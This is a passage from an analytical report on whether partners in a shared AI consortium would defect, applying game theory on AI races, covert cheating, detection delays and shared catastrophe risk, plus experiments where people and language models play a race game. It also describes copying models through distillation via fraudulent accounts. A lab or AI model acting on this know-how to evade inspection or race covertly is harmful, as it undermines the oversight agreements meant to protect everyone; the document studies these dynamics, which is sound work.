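Other reports suggest a much smaller gap between the two countries. Stanford University's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the lead at about 3% in October. Stanford also says the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas on Epoch AI's index every frontier model since 2023 has been American.

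Percentages can mislead because many tests are now too easy to tell good models apart. On a well-known set of science questions, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91.4% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 92.9%. On CAISI's own unpublished test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. Lags in months can mislead too, because capabilities jump with each release and the result depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next better American model, the next worse one or a smooth trend. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers the trend.

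Rivals stay close partly because they can copy a model through its answers. In a method called distillation, a company asks a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. In a joint report with another committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that major Chinese developers did this to American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The committees want tougher measures against Chinese AI and may overstate how much of its progress comes from copying. But if copying matters as much as they think, stopping it should widen the gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that a crackdown on distillation, together with export controls, could leave China up to nine months behind.

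Even if a consortium guards the weights of its shared model, a member with ordinary access could copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, by asking it questions and training another model on the answers.

Some people expect AI to behave like a normal technology, which may have large effects but spreads slowly. Firms need years to reorganise around a new tool, and customers and regulators need time to trust it. Smartphone ownership took about four years to rise from 10% to 50%, and Sytsma uses that as a rough guide to how quickly a gap in AI use might close. In the usual economic version of this view, rivals imitate and invest until they catch up, and only the timing is in real doubt.

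If that is right, a six-month lead would end before the leader had gained much from it. The argument is weaker for cyberattacks and AI research, because a lab can use a better model for either as soon as training is finished, without waiting for the rest of the economy.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Most of these measurements cover only models that companies have released. Epoch AI warns that the leading companies sometimes hold back their best ones, so the true gap may be larger. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. UK AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. When CAISI tested how far models could get in attacking Chrome, Mythos Preview reached 57% of the possible milestones and GLM-5.2 reached 21%.

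Holding Mythos Preview back did not preserve its lead for long, at least in cyberattacks. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American AI company reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, which makes the GLM series, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Outsiders had learned of Mythos Preview five months earlier. Anthropic must have had it for some time before that, so its real lead was longer, but probably not by years.

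A state that defected could be much more secretive than Anthropic, which announced Mythos Preview and let selected outsiders use it. If the state told nobody about its model, rivals would have none of its answers to train on and no hint of what was possible. But it would also earn nothing from customers, so secrecy would be a better fit for a government that wanted AI for research or for attacking others than for one that hoped to get rich by selling it.

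The rivals in these comparisons also had their own chips and plenty of money. Partners that had put most of their chips into a shared cluster and then lost it to the host might take much longer to catch up.

### Acting on a guess

A government considering defection would not know which of these estimates was right. Advisers who expected an intelligence explosion might tell it that a six-month lead would be decisive, while those who trusted the measured lags would say that the same lead would be gone within a year. If the government believed a lead would be decisive, it could defect and break up the consortium even if that belief was wrong.

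Lord Cherwell feared that the owner of an enrichment plant could dictate terms to the world. This proved exaggerated, since the United States built the plants and never had that power. But in 1941 the fear gave Britain a reason to stay out of a joint project while Britain was still ahead.

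## How large must the prize be before defecting pays?

Whether defection pays depends on the size of the prize, the chance of success, how much the defector would lose by failing, and how the partners respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can take those responses into account. Most existing models describe countries racing each other, so they need some changes to fit partners in a joint venture.

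### A race between two countries

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, models the race as a deliberately simple game. Two countries each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by spending less on safety. One country comes first, which is worth *A*, and the other comes second, which is worth *B*. If both choose the same pace, they have even odds of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other still has a chance *x* of coming first, where *x* is less than one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which stands for dangers such as accidents, misuse and war.

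Suppose the other country keeps to the normal pace. A country that does the same can expect 0.5*A* + 0.5*B*. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating is better when

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*.

The left side is the extra chance of winning, multiplied by the difference between first and second place. If the other country accelerates, both bear the cost *c* anyway, so accelerating too improves a country's odds without adding to that cost. So when the condition holds, accelerating is the better choice whatever the other country does.

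For example, suppose first place is worth 10, second place is worth 2, the shared cost is 1, and the slower country has a 30% chance of winning. The left side is then 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, which is more than 1. The table gives the expected payoffs, with country 1's payoff first in each pair.

| | Country 2 keeps to the normal pace | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 keeps to the normal pace | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
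| Country 1 accelerates | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

Each country gains 0.6 by accelerating alone, but if both accelerate, they get 5 each instead of 6. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each player does better by defecting, but both end up worse off if they both defect. With these odds and this cost, the dilemma arises once first place is worth at least 5 more than second. If the slower country's chance of finishing first were 10% instead of 30%, a difference of 2.5 would be enough.

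If the shared cost were 2, a country that accelerated alone would get only 5.6, so neither would want to go first. But each would still accelerate if it expected the other to, since it would get 4 by accelerating and 2.4 by holding back. Abraham and colleagues conclude that even countries with a shared interest in going slowly need some way to check on each other.

For members of a consortium, accelerating would mean running a secret parallel project. Judging by the game, they should worry more about the gap between first and second place than about the total value of AI, because even a technology worth trillions creates little temptation to defect if the runner-up gets nearly as much.

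The RAND game treats the two countries as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one a head start and finds that a race is hardest to avoid when the two are nearly level. If the leader is well ahead and fears losing control of its AI, it may choose to pause. The trailing country may race anyway, because the pause gives it a small chance of overtaking. In a consortium, the strongest member might therefore be content with the rules while a weaker one is tempted to cheat.

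### When punishment comes too late

Partners in a consortium deal with each other year after year, which usually makes cooperation easier. Let *C* be what a member gets each year by cooperating, *T* what it gets in the year it defects, and *R* what it gets each year once its partners have started to punish it. If the punishment never ends, the member does better by cooperating as long as

patience ≥ (*T* − *C*) / (*T* − *R*),

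where patience is the value it places on a payoff next year, as a fraction of the same payoff today. If cooperation is worth 10 a year, a defection 20 and the punished years 5 each, patience must be at least 0.67. If the defection is worth 1,000, the figure is 0.995. The required patience never quite reaches 1, so in theory a patient enough member would stay loyal however large the prize.

*Who's Driving?* (Young, 2025) uses this formula to argue that an AGI consortium could be stable. In this consortium, core members share their model weights, and any member confirmed to have broken the rules automatically loses access within 72 hours. Two assumptions in the underlying theorem weaken the argument. The first is that everyone sees every defection, whereas audits in Young's own model miss one in five. The second is that there will always be another round in which to punish the defector.

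That is a fair assumption for an enrichment plant, because a country that cheated its partners this year would still need fuel, trade and allies next year. AGI could be different, and Abraham and colleagues account for this in a second version of their game. In each round, AGI arrives with probability *q* and the game ends. (They use *p* for the probability that it does not.) Both countries promise to keep to the normal pace, and if either breaks the promise, both accelerate from the next round onwards.

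With the numbers from the table, and ignoring any income before AGI, cooperation is worth 6. A country that defects gets 6.6 if AGI arrives in that same round. If it does not, the other country starts racing too, and each can expect 5. Defection is therefore worth

*q* × 6.6 + (1 − *q*) × 5 = 5 + 1.6*q*.

This is less than 6 as long as *q* is below 62.5%. More generally, cooperation holds when *c* is greater than *q* × (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). The table shows the largest gap between first and second place at which cooperation still holds, if the shared cost is 1 and the slower country has a 30% chance of coming first.

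| Chance that AGI arrives before the partner responds | Largest gap between first and second place |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 25% | 20 |
| 50% | 10 |
| 100% | 5 |

When AGI is far off, the threat of punishment keeps cooperation stable for a prize up to 20 times as large as in the one-off game, but the threat is useless if AGI is certain to arrive before anyone can react. Slow detection weakens the threat in the same way as an early arrival. If the chance of AGI is 10% a round and the partner needs seven rounds to notice the cheating, AGI has a 52% chance of arriving first, and the largest safe gap falls from 50 to less than 10. The chance of AGI is the same in every round of RAND's game, but racing would presumably bring AGI closer and weaken the threat further.

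Income from the joint venture also does less to deter defection as AGI approaches. If *q* is the chance that AGI arrives in a given round, an average of (1 − *q*)/*q* rounds come before the one in which it arrives. That is nine rounds if the chance is 10%, but only one if it is 50%. A member that earns a little more each year by cooperating will care about nine more years of that income, but not much about one. A consortium could therefore be stable for a decade and then come under strain because its members had started to believe AGI was near.

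James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the extreme case. Two gunslingers would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. How often they expect to meet doesn't matter, because the one who gets shot cannot retaliate. A member that lost an AI race would probably survive, but if the winner no longer needed its trade or goodwill, the loser would have little left to threaten it with.

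So partners would have to catch a defector before its lead became decisive. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how likely that must be. Two rival countries have agreed to pause AI development, and one secretly continues. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own program and they race. If not, the defector keeps its gain. To make defecting unattractive, the chance of timely detection has to be at least (*T* − *C*)/(*T* − *R*), the same fraction as the patience threshold. In Gan's example, a successful breakout (*T*) is worth 3.2, cooperation (*C*) 2.5 and an open race (*R*) 1.0, so a 32% chance of detection is enough. At that rate defecting is no better than cooperating on average, but a country that tried it anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

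Gan's payoffs depend on how much each country values strategic control, set at 4 in the example, and cooperating countries each keep half of it. If the value were 10 instead, Gan's formulas would require a 54% chance of detection. As the value increases further, the required chance rises towards 70% but never passes it, because the half that a country keeps by cooperating also becomes more valuable. For a country whose share was only a tenth, the required chance would rise towards 96%. A member's temptation to defect therefore depends on how large the prize is compared with its own share.

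Detection also has to become faster over time. Gan assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later it would need less than six months, even though the visible gap between their models had not changed. Inspectors would then need to be about twice as likely to find the cheating in any given month. In Gan's example, neither country would be willing to pay for the necessary monitoring after about 19 months. That figure depends on invented costs, but a consortium would face the same problem if its members kept buying chips outside the joint cluster.

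### A condition for a stable agreement

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask how large the prize can be before a party to an AI agreement gains by defecting. They study hardware-enabled guarantees, which are tamper-resistant devices on AI chips that prove or limit what the chips do. In their model, two powers have agreed to restrain their AI development, but either can cheat. If one does, the agreement collapses and they race.

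Let cooperation be worth 1 to each side. *W* is the value of winning the race, measured against that 1. *r* is the risk that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and *d* is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not. Losing is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. The agreement is stable when

*W* × (1 − *r*) × *d* < 1.

The left side is the average payoff from defecting. Dividing both sides by *W* × (1 − *r*) gives the highest chance of winning at which members still prefer to cooperate:

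*d* < 1 / (*W* × (1 − *r*)).

Aarne and Petrie take a prize of 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe as their main case. Defection would then pay only if a power's chance of winning were above 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 0.74, which is almost three-to-one odds. They chose 1.5 as a compromise, since the prize would be between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount, but close to 1 if states mostly wanted to keep what they had. The 10% is a judgement based partly on a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more.

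The paper contains a slip about when cooperation is stable even if the defector is certain to win. It gives the condition as a risk of catastrophe above 1/*W*. With *d* set to 1, however, the stability condition becomes *W* × (1 − *r*) < 1, and this holds when

*r* > 1 − 1/*W*.

Both versions give a threshold of 50% when the prize is 2, which may be why the mistake is easy to miss. For a prize of 1.5, the correct threshold is 33% and the paper's is 67%, which is too strict. For a prize of 3, the correct threshold is 67% and the paper's is 33%, which would make some unstable agreements look safe. At a 40% risk, for example, a defector with better than 56% odds would still gain. The mistake does not affect the figure of 0.74.

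Even the corrected rule probably overstates how much a high risk deters defection. Aarne and Petrie point out that a defector sure of winning could give up some of its lead to proceed more carefully. That would lower the risk and make defection attractive again.

The same formula can compare an AI cluster with the older ventures. The prizes and risks in the table are illustrative, not measured. For a plant or an accelerator, *d* is the chance that the defection succeeds.

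| Venture | Prize *W* | Risk of shared catastrophe *r* | Defection pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator that its host seizes | 0.5 | 0 | Never pays |
| Enrichment plant, for a member that wants reactor fuel | 1.1 | 0 | 91% |
| Enrichment plant, for a member that wants a bomb | 3 | 0 | 33% |
| AI cluster with a lead that soon fades | 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| AI cluster with a large, lasting lead | 3 | 10% | 37% |
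| AI cluster with a decisive lead | 10 | 10% | 11% |

The prize for seizing the accelerator is below 1 because the host would get mostly extra bills. The prize for reactor fuel is barely above 1 because other companies sell the same fuel. A member that badly wants a bomb is in much the same position as one that expects a large AI lead.

In the model, quick detection brings the defector's odds of winning back towards 50%, because both powers then start racing at about the same time. Odds of 50% are well below the limit of 74% for a prize of 1.5. But with a prize of 3 and a 10% risk, the limit is 37%, so even immediate detection would not be enough on its own to stop a member from defecting.

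Defecting becomes worthwhile when an AI lead is worth more than about 2.2 times as much to a country as staying in the agreement, since 2.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 is roughly 1. If a race carried no risk of catastrophe, the threshold would be exactly 2. Both thresholds are far below the hundredfold income gaps that Sytsma's simulations often produced, so a lead could break an agreement of this kind without making a country ruler of the world.

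### From rival blocs to partners

The model describes two rival blocs, and several of its assumptions do not fit members of one venture. Losing is worth nothing in the model, as bad as a catastrophe. A country that lost an AI race to an ally would probably keep its territory and some access to the technology. If *L* is what the loser keeps, the condition becomes

(1 − *r*) × (*d* × *W* + (1 − *d*) × *L*) < 1.

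With a 10% risk, letting the loser keep half the value of cooperation lowers the limit from 74% to 61% for a prize of 1.5, and from 37% to 24% for a prize of 3. Friendship between the members might make them less willing to cheat, but it also gives them less to fear from a failed attempt.

Rival blocs also have their own chips and laboratories, so each can start racing as soon as it discovers the cheating. Consortium members that have put most of their chips into the shared cluster cannot do that if the host seizes it, however quickly they find out. If the host then has an 80% chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a prize of 1.4 would be enough to make the seizure worthwhile.

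Other differences favour the consortium. In the model, there is only one opponent, and the whole agreement collapses when someone cheats. If one of nine consortium members copied the weights and left, the other eight could continue together with the original AI model and most of the chips. If that cut the defector's chance of winning to 20%, the prize would have to be above 5.6 for defecting to pay. A working consortium also supplies its members with AI models and income, while an agreement between rivals mainly keeps them out of danger. Staying in the consortium could therefore be worth more relative to any given prize.

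Finally, the model assumes that both powers cooperate on equal terms. In MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would own 52% of the equity and each of the other founders about 2%. If the value of staying were proportional to equity, and a winner took everything, the prize would be 1.9 for the United States and 53 for a small founder. With a 10% risk, the United States would need a 58% chance of winning for defecting to be worthwhile, while the small founder would need only 2%. Equity is a crude measure, because a small country may value its access to the models and its safety far more than its dividends. The small country's real chance of winning may also be well below 2%.

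### Why a promise of restraint may not be believed

These conditions assume that a member defects in order to win. A member might also break up a consortium because it expected a partner to become too strong, even if nobody had cheated. This is a commitment problem like the one that made the Baruch Plan fail, and Fearon shows that it can occur even between countries that understand each other perfectly.

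War destroys lives and property, so two countries should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail is that a country hides its strength or its intentions. Another is that one side may grow stronger and want better terms, and no higher authority can hold it to the settlement. The weakening side may then attack early, even if it doesn't expect its rival to attack later, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peace once the rival is stronger. German leaders worried about Russia's growing army in this way before 1914. Russia could have promised not to use its new strength in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to the promise.

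*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) derives the general rule that conflict follows when power shifts too fast for the partners' gain from avoiding a fight to make up for it. In a simple example, two partners share the benefits of a venture every year, and both care about the future almost as much as the present. One of them would have a 30% chance of taking everything in a fight this year, and a 70% chance from next year onwards. Fighting destroys 20% of the value.

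1. If the partners fight now, the declining one has a 70% chance of getting the remaining 80%. On average that is 56% of the original benefits.
2. If it waits, the rising partner will have the 70% chance. The rising partner can then demand 56% under threat of a fight, which leaves 44% for the other.
3. The declining partner therefore prefers to fight now.

Both partners would be better off with a permanent split of 60% for the declining partner and 40% for the rising one than with a fight this year. The rising partner can expect only 24% from a fight now. But next year it could get 56%, so its promise to keep accepting 40% is not credible. It could offer the declining partner a larger share this year, but one year's gain cannot make up for the losses in all the years that follow.

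If *s* is the increase in the rising partner's chance of winning and *f* is the fraction that a fight destroys, Powell's rule for very patient partners becomes

*s* × (1 − *f*) > *f*.

When a fight destroys 20% of the value, the partners fight if their chances of winning shift by more than 25 percentage points. Breaking up a consortium would presumably destroy much less value than a war. If it destroyed only 5%, a shift of just over 5 points would be enough. The partners could act early without violence, for instance by taking back the chips on their own territory or refusing to share new research.

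The same rule applies to the advantage of moving first. Suppose a member has a 60% chance of ending up in control if it strikes first, and 40% if its partner does. Striking first then improves its odds by 20 points. If a break-up destroys 10% of the value, that advantage is worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of the original value, which is more than the 0.1 lost, so no division of the benefits will keep both members from striking. The change in power may also be hard to see. In Gan's pause, a country gains the ability to break out quickly without improving its best model.

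*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this reasoning to the United States, asking how it could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI lead to threaten their survival. Public promises are normally somewhat credible because a government that breaks them loses trust abroad, but a country with a decisive lead might no longer need that trust. Spending money on gestures of goodwill would not prove much either, because a government that planned to exploit its lead would have even more reason to make them. Washington's intentions could also change, since different people may be in office by the time it gains the lead.

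They still think restraint could work if rivals were uncertain. A government that doubts that a decisive lead is possible, or expects to catch up later, can hold back without a perfect guarantee as long as it finds waiting less dangerous than acting now. Partners in a consortium would also have the advantage of seeing much of each other's work, although seeing that one member was about to pull ahead could alarm the others more than not knowing.

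History also gives some reason to doubt that the commitment problem alone would break up a venture. Fearon notes that European leaders in 1914 believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks this advantage usually makes other disputes harder to settle and seldom causes a war by itself. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not explain how fighting would solve the commitment problem. The objection applies to a consortium too, because a member expelled with half the chips would still have them and might pull ahead of its former partners.

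To remove the danger, the partners would have to change who holds the sources of power. Fearon observes that a rising state can have good reason to give away some of its new strength, because this may save it from attack. European states sometimes did so in the age of balance-of-power politics, when a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. In an AI consortium, a member about to pull ahead could give away some of its strength by placing more of its chips on its partners' territory, as long as it could not easily take them back.

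## Does the danger of a shared catastrophe hold partners together?

Some AI disasters would hurt everyone. A consortium member that broke away, rushed to train a powerful model and lost control of it would suffer along with its former partners. The conditions in the previous section use a fixed risk *r* of such a disaster, but a defector could lower that risk by working more slowly and carefully.

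### Why teams cut safety in a race they could all lose

The formal argument goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so teams don't care who succeeds when *e* is 0, and consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

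Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows how capable any of them is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by *μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

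or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *μ* at 1, two bitter enemies choose a safety level of 0.5, so there is a 50% chance of disaster. With five such teams it is 80%. If the enmity is only 0.5, two teams take full precautions, though five still run a 60% risk.

The prospect of ruin doesn't stop teams from cutting safety, but they cut it less when they care less about beating each other. Friendly partners have less to fear from a failed defection, as the previous section found, but they also have little reason to risk a disaster to finish first, because they would be fairly content with each other's success. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams into joint projects, which lowers both their number and their enmity. A defection does the opposite, since it turns one project into two and the partners are unlikely to stay friends.

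### A danger that grows as AI outruns safety

Armstrong's teams each make a single choice and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold marks the level of AI capability that people know how to handle, and it rises at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster becomes possible at every moment, and the risk tends to grow as that firm gets further ahead of the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profits grow at a rate *α* when it develops at full speed and shrink at a smaller rate *β* when its rival does.

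The firms can avoid all risk by advancing in step with the threshold, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. Whether they do so depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing forever by as much as the changing hazard does. The last column of the table shows an example where *α* is 20% a year, *β* is 10% and the threshold rises at half the top speed.

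| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle on | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (*α* − *β*) | Only racing | Below 5% a year |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing | 5% to 10% a year |
| Above (1 − *g*) × *α* | Only pacing | Above 10% a year |

The lower limit is the extra growth in profits that both firms get if they race together instead of pacing together. When the hazard is smaller than that, racing is worth more than safety, and a firm that races gets at least the value of a joint race, whatever the other firm does. The upper limit is higher because a leader that slows down alone also lets its rival catch up. When the hazard is above the upper limit, the leader gains by pausing for a while, even if its rival never stops.

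When the hazard is moderate, both firms would prefer that they both slow down, but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. A consortium could help most in this range, because a treaty gives its members a way to agree to slow down. Fear of disaster will not keep members to the treaty if the hazard is low, and they may hardly need a treaty if it is high.

Even when the hazard is high, the leader may keep racing if AI is already far beyond the threshold, because during a long pause the danger would continue and the leader would lose its lead. Faster safety research and greater patience make pacing easier to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh count a disaster only as lost profits. A government would presumably also count its citizens' lives, which should make states more cautious than these firms.

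### Why hidden progress makes defection more attractive

In a second version of Fudenberg and Koh's game, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay, when the rival deploys a model. A firm can break the agreement and race until its rival finds out. After that, both race at the same speed, so the firm that broke the agreement keeps its lead until a disaster strikes.

In the middle range of hazard, pacing therefore lasts only if the partners discover cheating soon enough. In the same example, with a discount rate of 15% a year and a hazard that is constant once AI passes the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay in discovery at which pacing can last. The limit is about one year if the hazard is 5.5% a year and about six years if it is 7.5%. A greater hazard can thus partly make up for poor inspection.

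This seems to conflict with a result from Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams become more reckless as they learn more about capabilities. For two bitter enemies with *μ* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team can see both teams' capabilities, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But those teams choose only once, so they can use what they learn only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to cheating by racing, and that threat deters cheating better if they can see it early.

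A consortium is closer to the second case, since its members would deal with each other for years. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay. In a joint cluster, the partners' own staff could do this because they would see each new model during training, though they would not see a member's secret project elsewhere.

### Three labs and one prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses an example with three labs to examine how much a common rule could slow a race. The example covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and another 5% goes to safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs,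 each lab keeps its business, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth as much as the three businesses together. Finishing a year earlier multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize, relative to a rival's, by 2.5.

The racing labs spend half of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint value, they spend 0.06% on capability research and finish in 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. The slower path is safer because safety researchers have more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive.

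These calibrations are illustrative, and the racing figures are inputs to the model. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at that speed. The figures for the common rule follow from the model, but they depend on guesses about how much safety research helps. If racing carried a 25% risk instead, a common rule would lower it to about 4%.

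Labs race because each considers only its own loss from a catastrophe that would harm all three, and because speeding up improves a lab's odds of winning the prize. The industry as a whole would accept another month of delay if it cut the total hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing lab would need a cut of about 8.3 points, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those. If the prize went to a lab at random, whatever its speed, the labs would take 55 months and the risk would be 12%, so removing the contest would eliminate most of the danger in this example. The contest matters less if the starting risk is 25%.

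Gan finds that sharing all research would remove both reasons. If every lab immediately published its findings on making AI more capable, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, so going faster would not improve a lab's odds. A lab's research would also bring everyone's arrival forward by the same amount, so the lab would weigh the full hazard of going faster against its own benefit. Each lab would then want the same slow pace that a common rule sets, and no one would have to enforce it.

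A joint cluster could have the same effect among its members while they keep to the agreement. They would all use the same models, so none would gain an advantage over another by speeding up the shared project. The result does not cover rivals outside the consortium, whose progress could still push the members to hurry. Gan also notes that private research outside the shared frontier would restart the competition.

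### What a lone defector would gain

Gan's formula can also show how much the shared danger deters a member from secretly going faster while the other two keep to the 69-month pace. The table gives payoffs in units of one lab's business, with the chance of catastrophe in brackets. Gan's version assumes that each lab contributes a third of the industry's hazard. The last column instead assumes that the defector's project carries the full hazard of its speed, which may better fit a consortium where one shared project becomes two.

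| What the member does | Its chance of the prize | Payoff if its project carries a third of the hazard | Payoff if its project carries all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the rule and finishes in 69 months | 33% | 1.59 (6%) | 1.59 (6%) |
| Goes somewhat faster and finishes in 55 months | 59% | 2.22 (8%) | 2.00 (17%) |
| Races and finishes in 18 months | 96% | 2.24 (40%) | 0.87 (76%) |

In the last column, the danger deters the defector only from an all-out race, which would leave it much worse off than staying. It would still gain about a quarter by finishing 14 months before its partners, even though this nearly triples the chance of catastrophe. In Gan's version, it would gain from either kind of cheating. These calculations assume that the defector has a full-sized cluster of its own and that its partners never react, so they show the temptation at its strongest.

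A shared danger may therefore have more effect on how members cheat than on whether they do. Partners who watched only for a sudden, reckless sprint would miss the more profitable way to cheat, which is to build a modest lead secretly and fairly carefully.

### A rule that leaves speed free

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits each company to four layers of protection: the company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour, a separate internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor examines them, and an independent board committee oversees the results. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

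Gan concludes that a jointly owned cluster will not slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much from going faster. The cluster's audits might make the labs do more safety research, which would help somewhat. If every racing lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. That figure assumes the labs respond to the extra safety by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, and the risk would fall further if they did not. If the labs used the same share for safety and also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4%.

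A single company could not make up for the missing limit by slowing down alone. If one company slowed to the coordinated pace, the other two would reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk would still be 57%. Turning the accord into law would not be enough either, because companies could pass every audit and still race.

The founders of an AI consortium could make the same mistake if their treaty regulated safety inside the shared cluster but ignored what members did elsewhere. "Intelsat for AGI" proposes a limit on outside training runs to prevent this.

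### How people and language models play the race

These models describe players who calculate perfectly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 340 people play a simple online race in pairs, with each player running an imaginary technology company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more in that round. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

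The winner could then lose everything they had earned. The probability of this was the group's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. The table compares what people did with the average payoff if both players had stuck to one choice for nine rounds, the expected length of a game.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Payoff each if both always choose Safe | Payoff each if both always choose Unsafe |
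|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 90%, a pair that always chose Safe would have earned more than eight times as much as a pair that always chose Unsafe. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time, about as often as when the maximum risk was 60%. The other player's last move predicted a player's choice much better than the level of risk did. Seeing a rival choose Unsafe roughly doubled the odds that a player would do so next. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. These last two analyses were not planned in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of risk levels. Players' risk-taking in a separate gambling task did not predict how they raced.

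Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared the results with these human data. The models played only each other. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%, compared with 56% for people.

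Some models responded to risk much more strongly than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, while GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed. In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, while the newer GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Adding competitors had no consistent effect, though the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

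These choices may not reflect much strategy. Pham and colleagues tested how well an older, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Instructions also strongly affected the choices, and telling a model that it was running a bold company instead of a cautious one raised its Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If a government asked such a model whether to defect, the advice might mostly reflect the government's own attitude.

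In the game, a setback hurts only the winner who took the risks, so the game does not test a shared catastrophe. Players could protect themselves by choosing Safe. In a real AI race, a careful state could still suffer from a rival's accident, so restraint would protect it less. The stakes were also tiny, and the players had no treaty and could not talk to each other. The experiment does show that many people copy a rival's risky move even when it is likely to cost them money. A suspicion that one partner was cheating might therefore spread through a consortium faster than the danger alone would justify.

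### Leaders who doubt the danger

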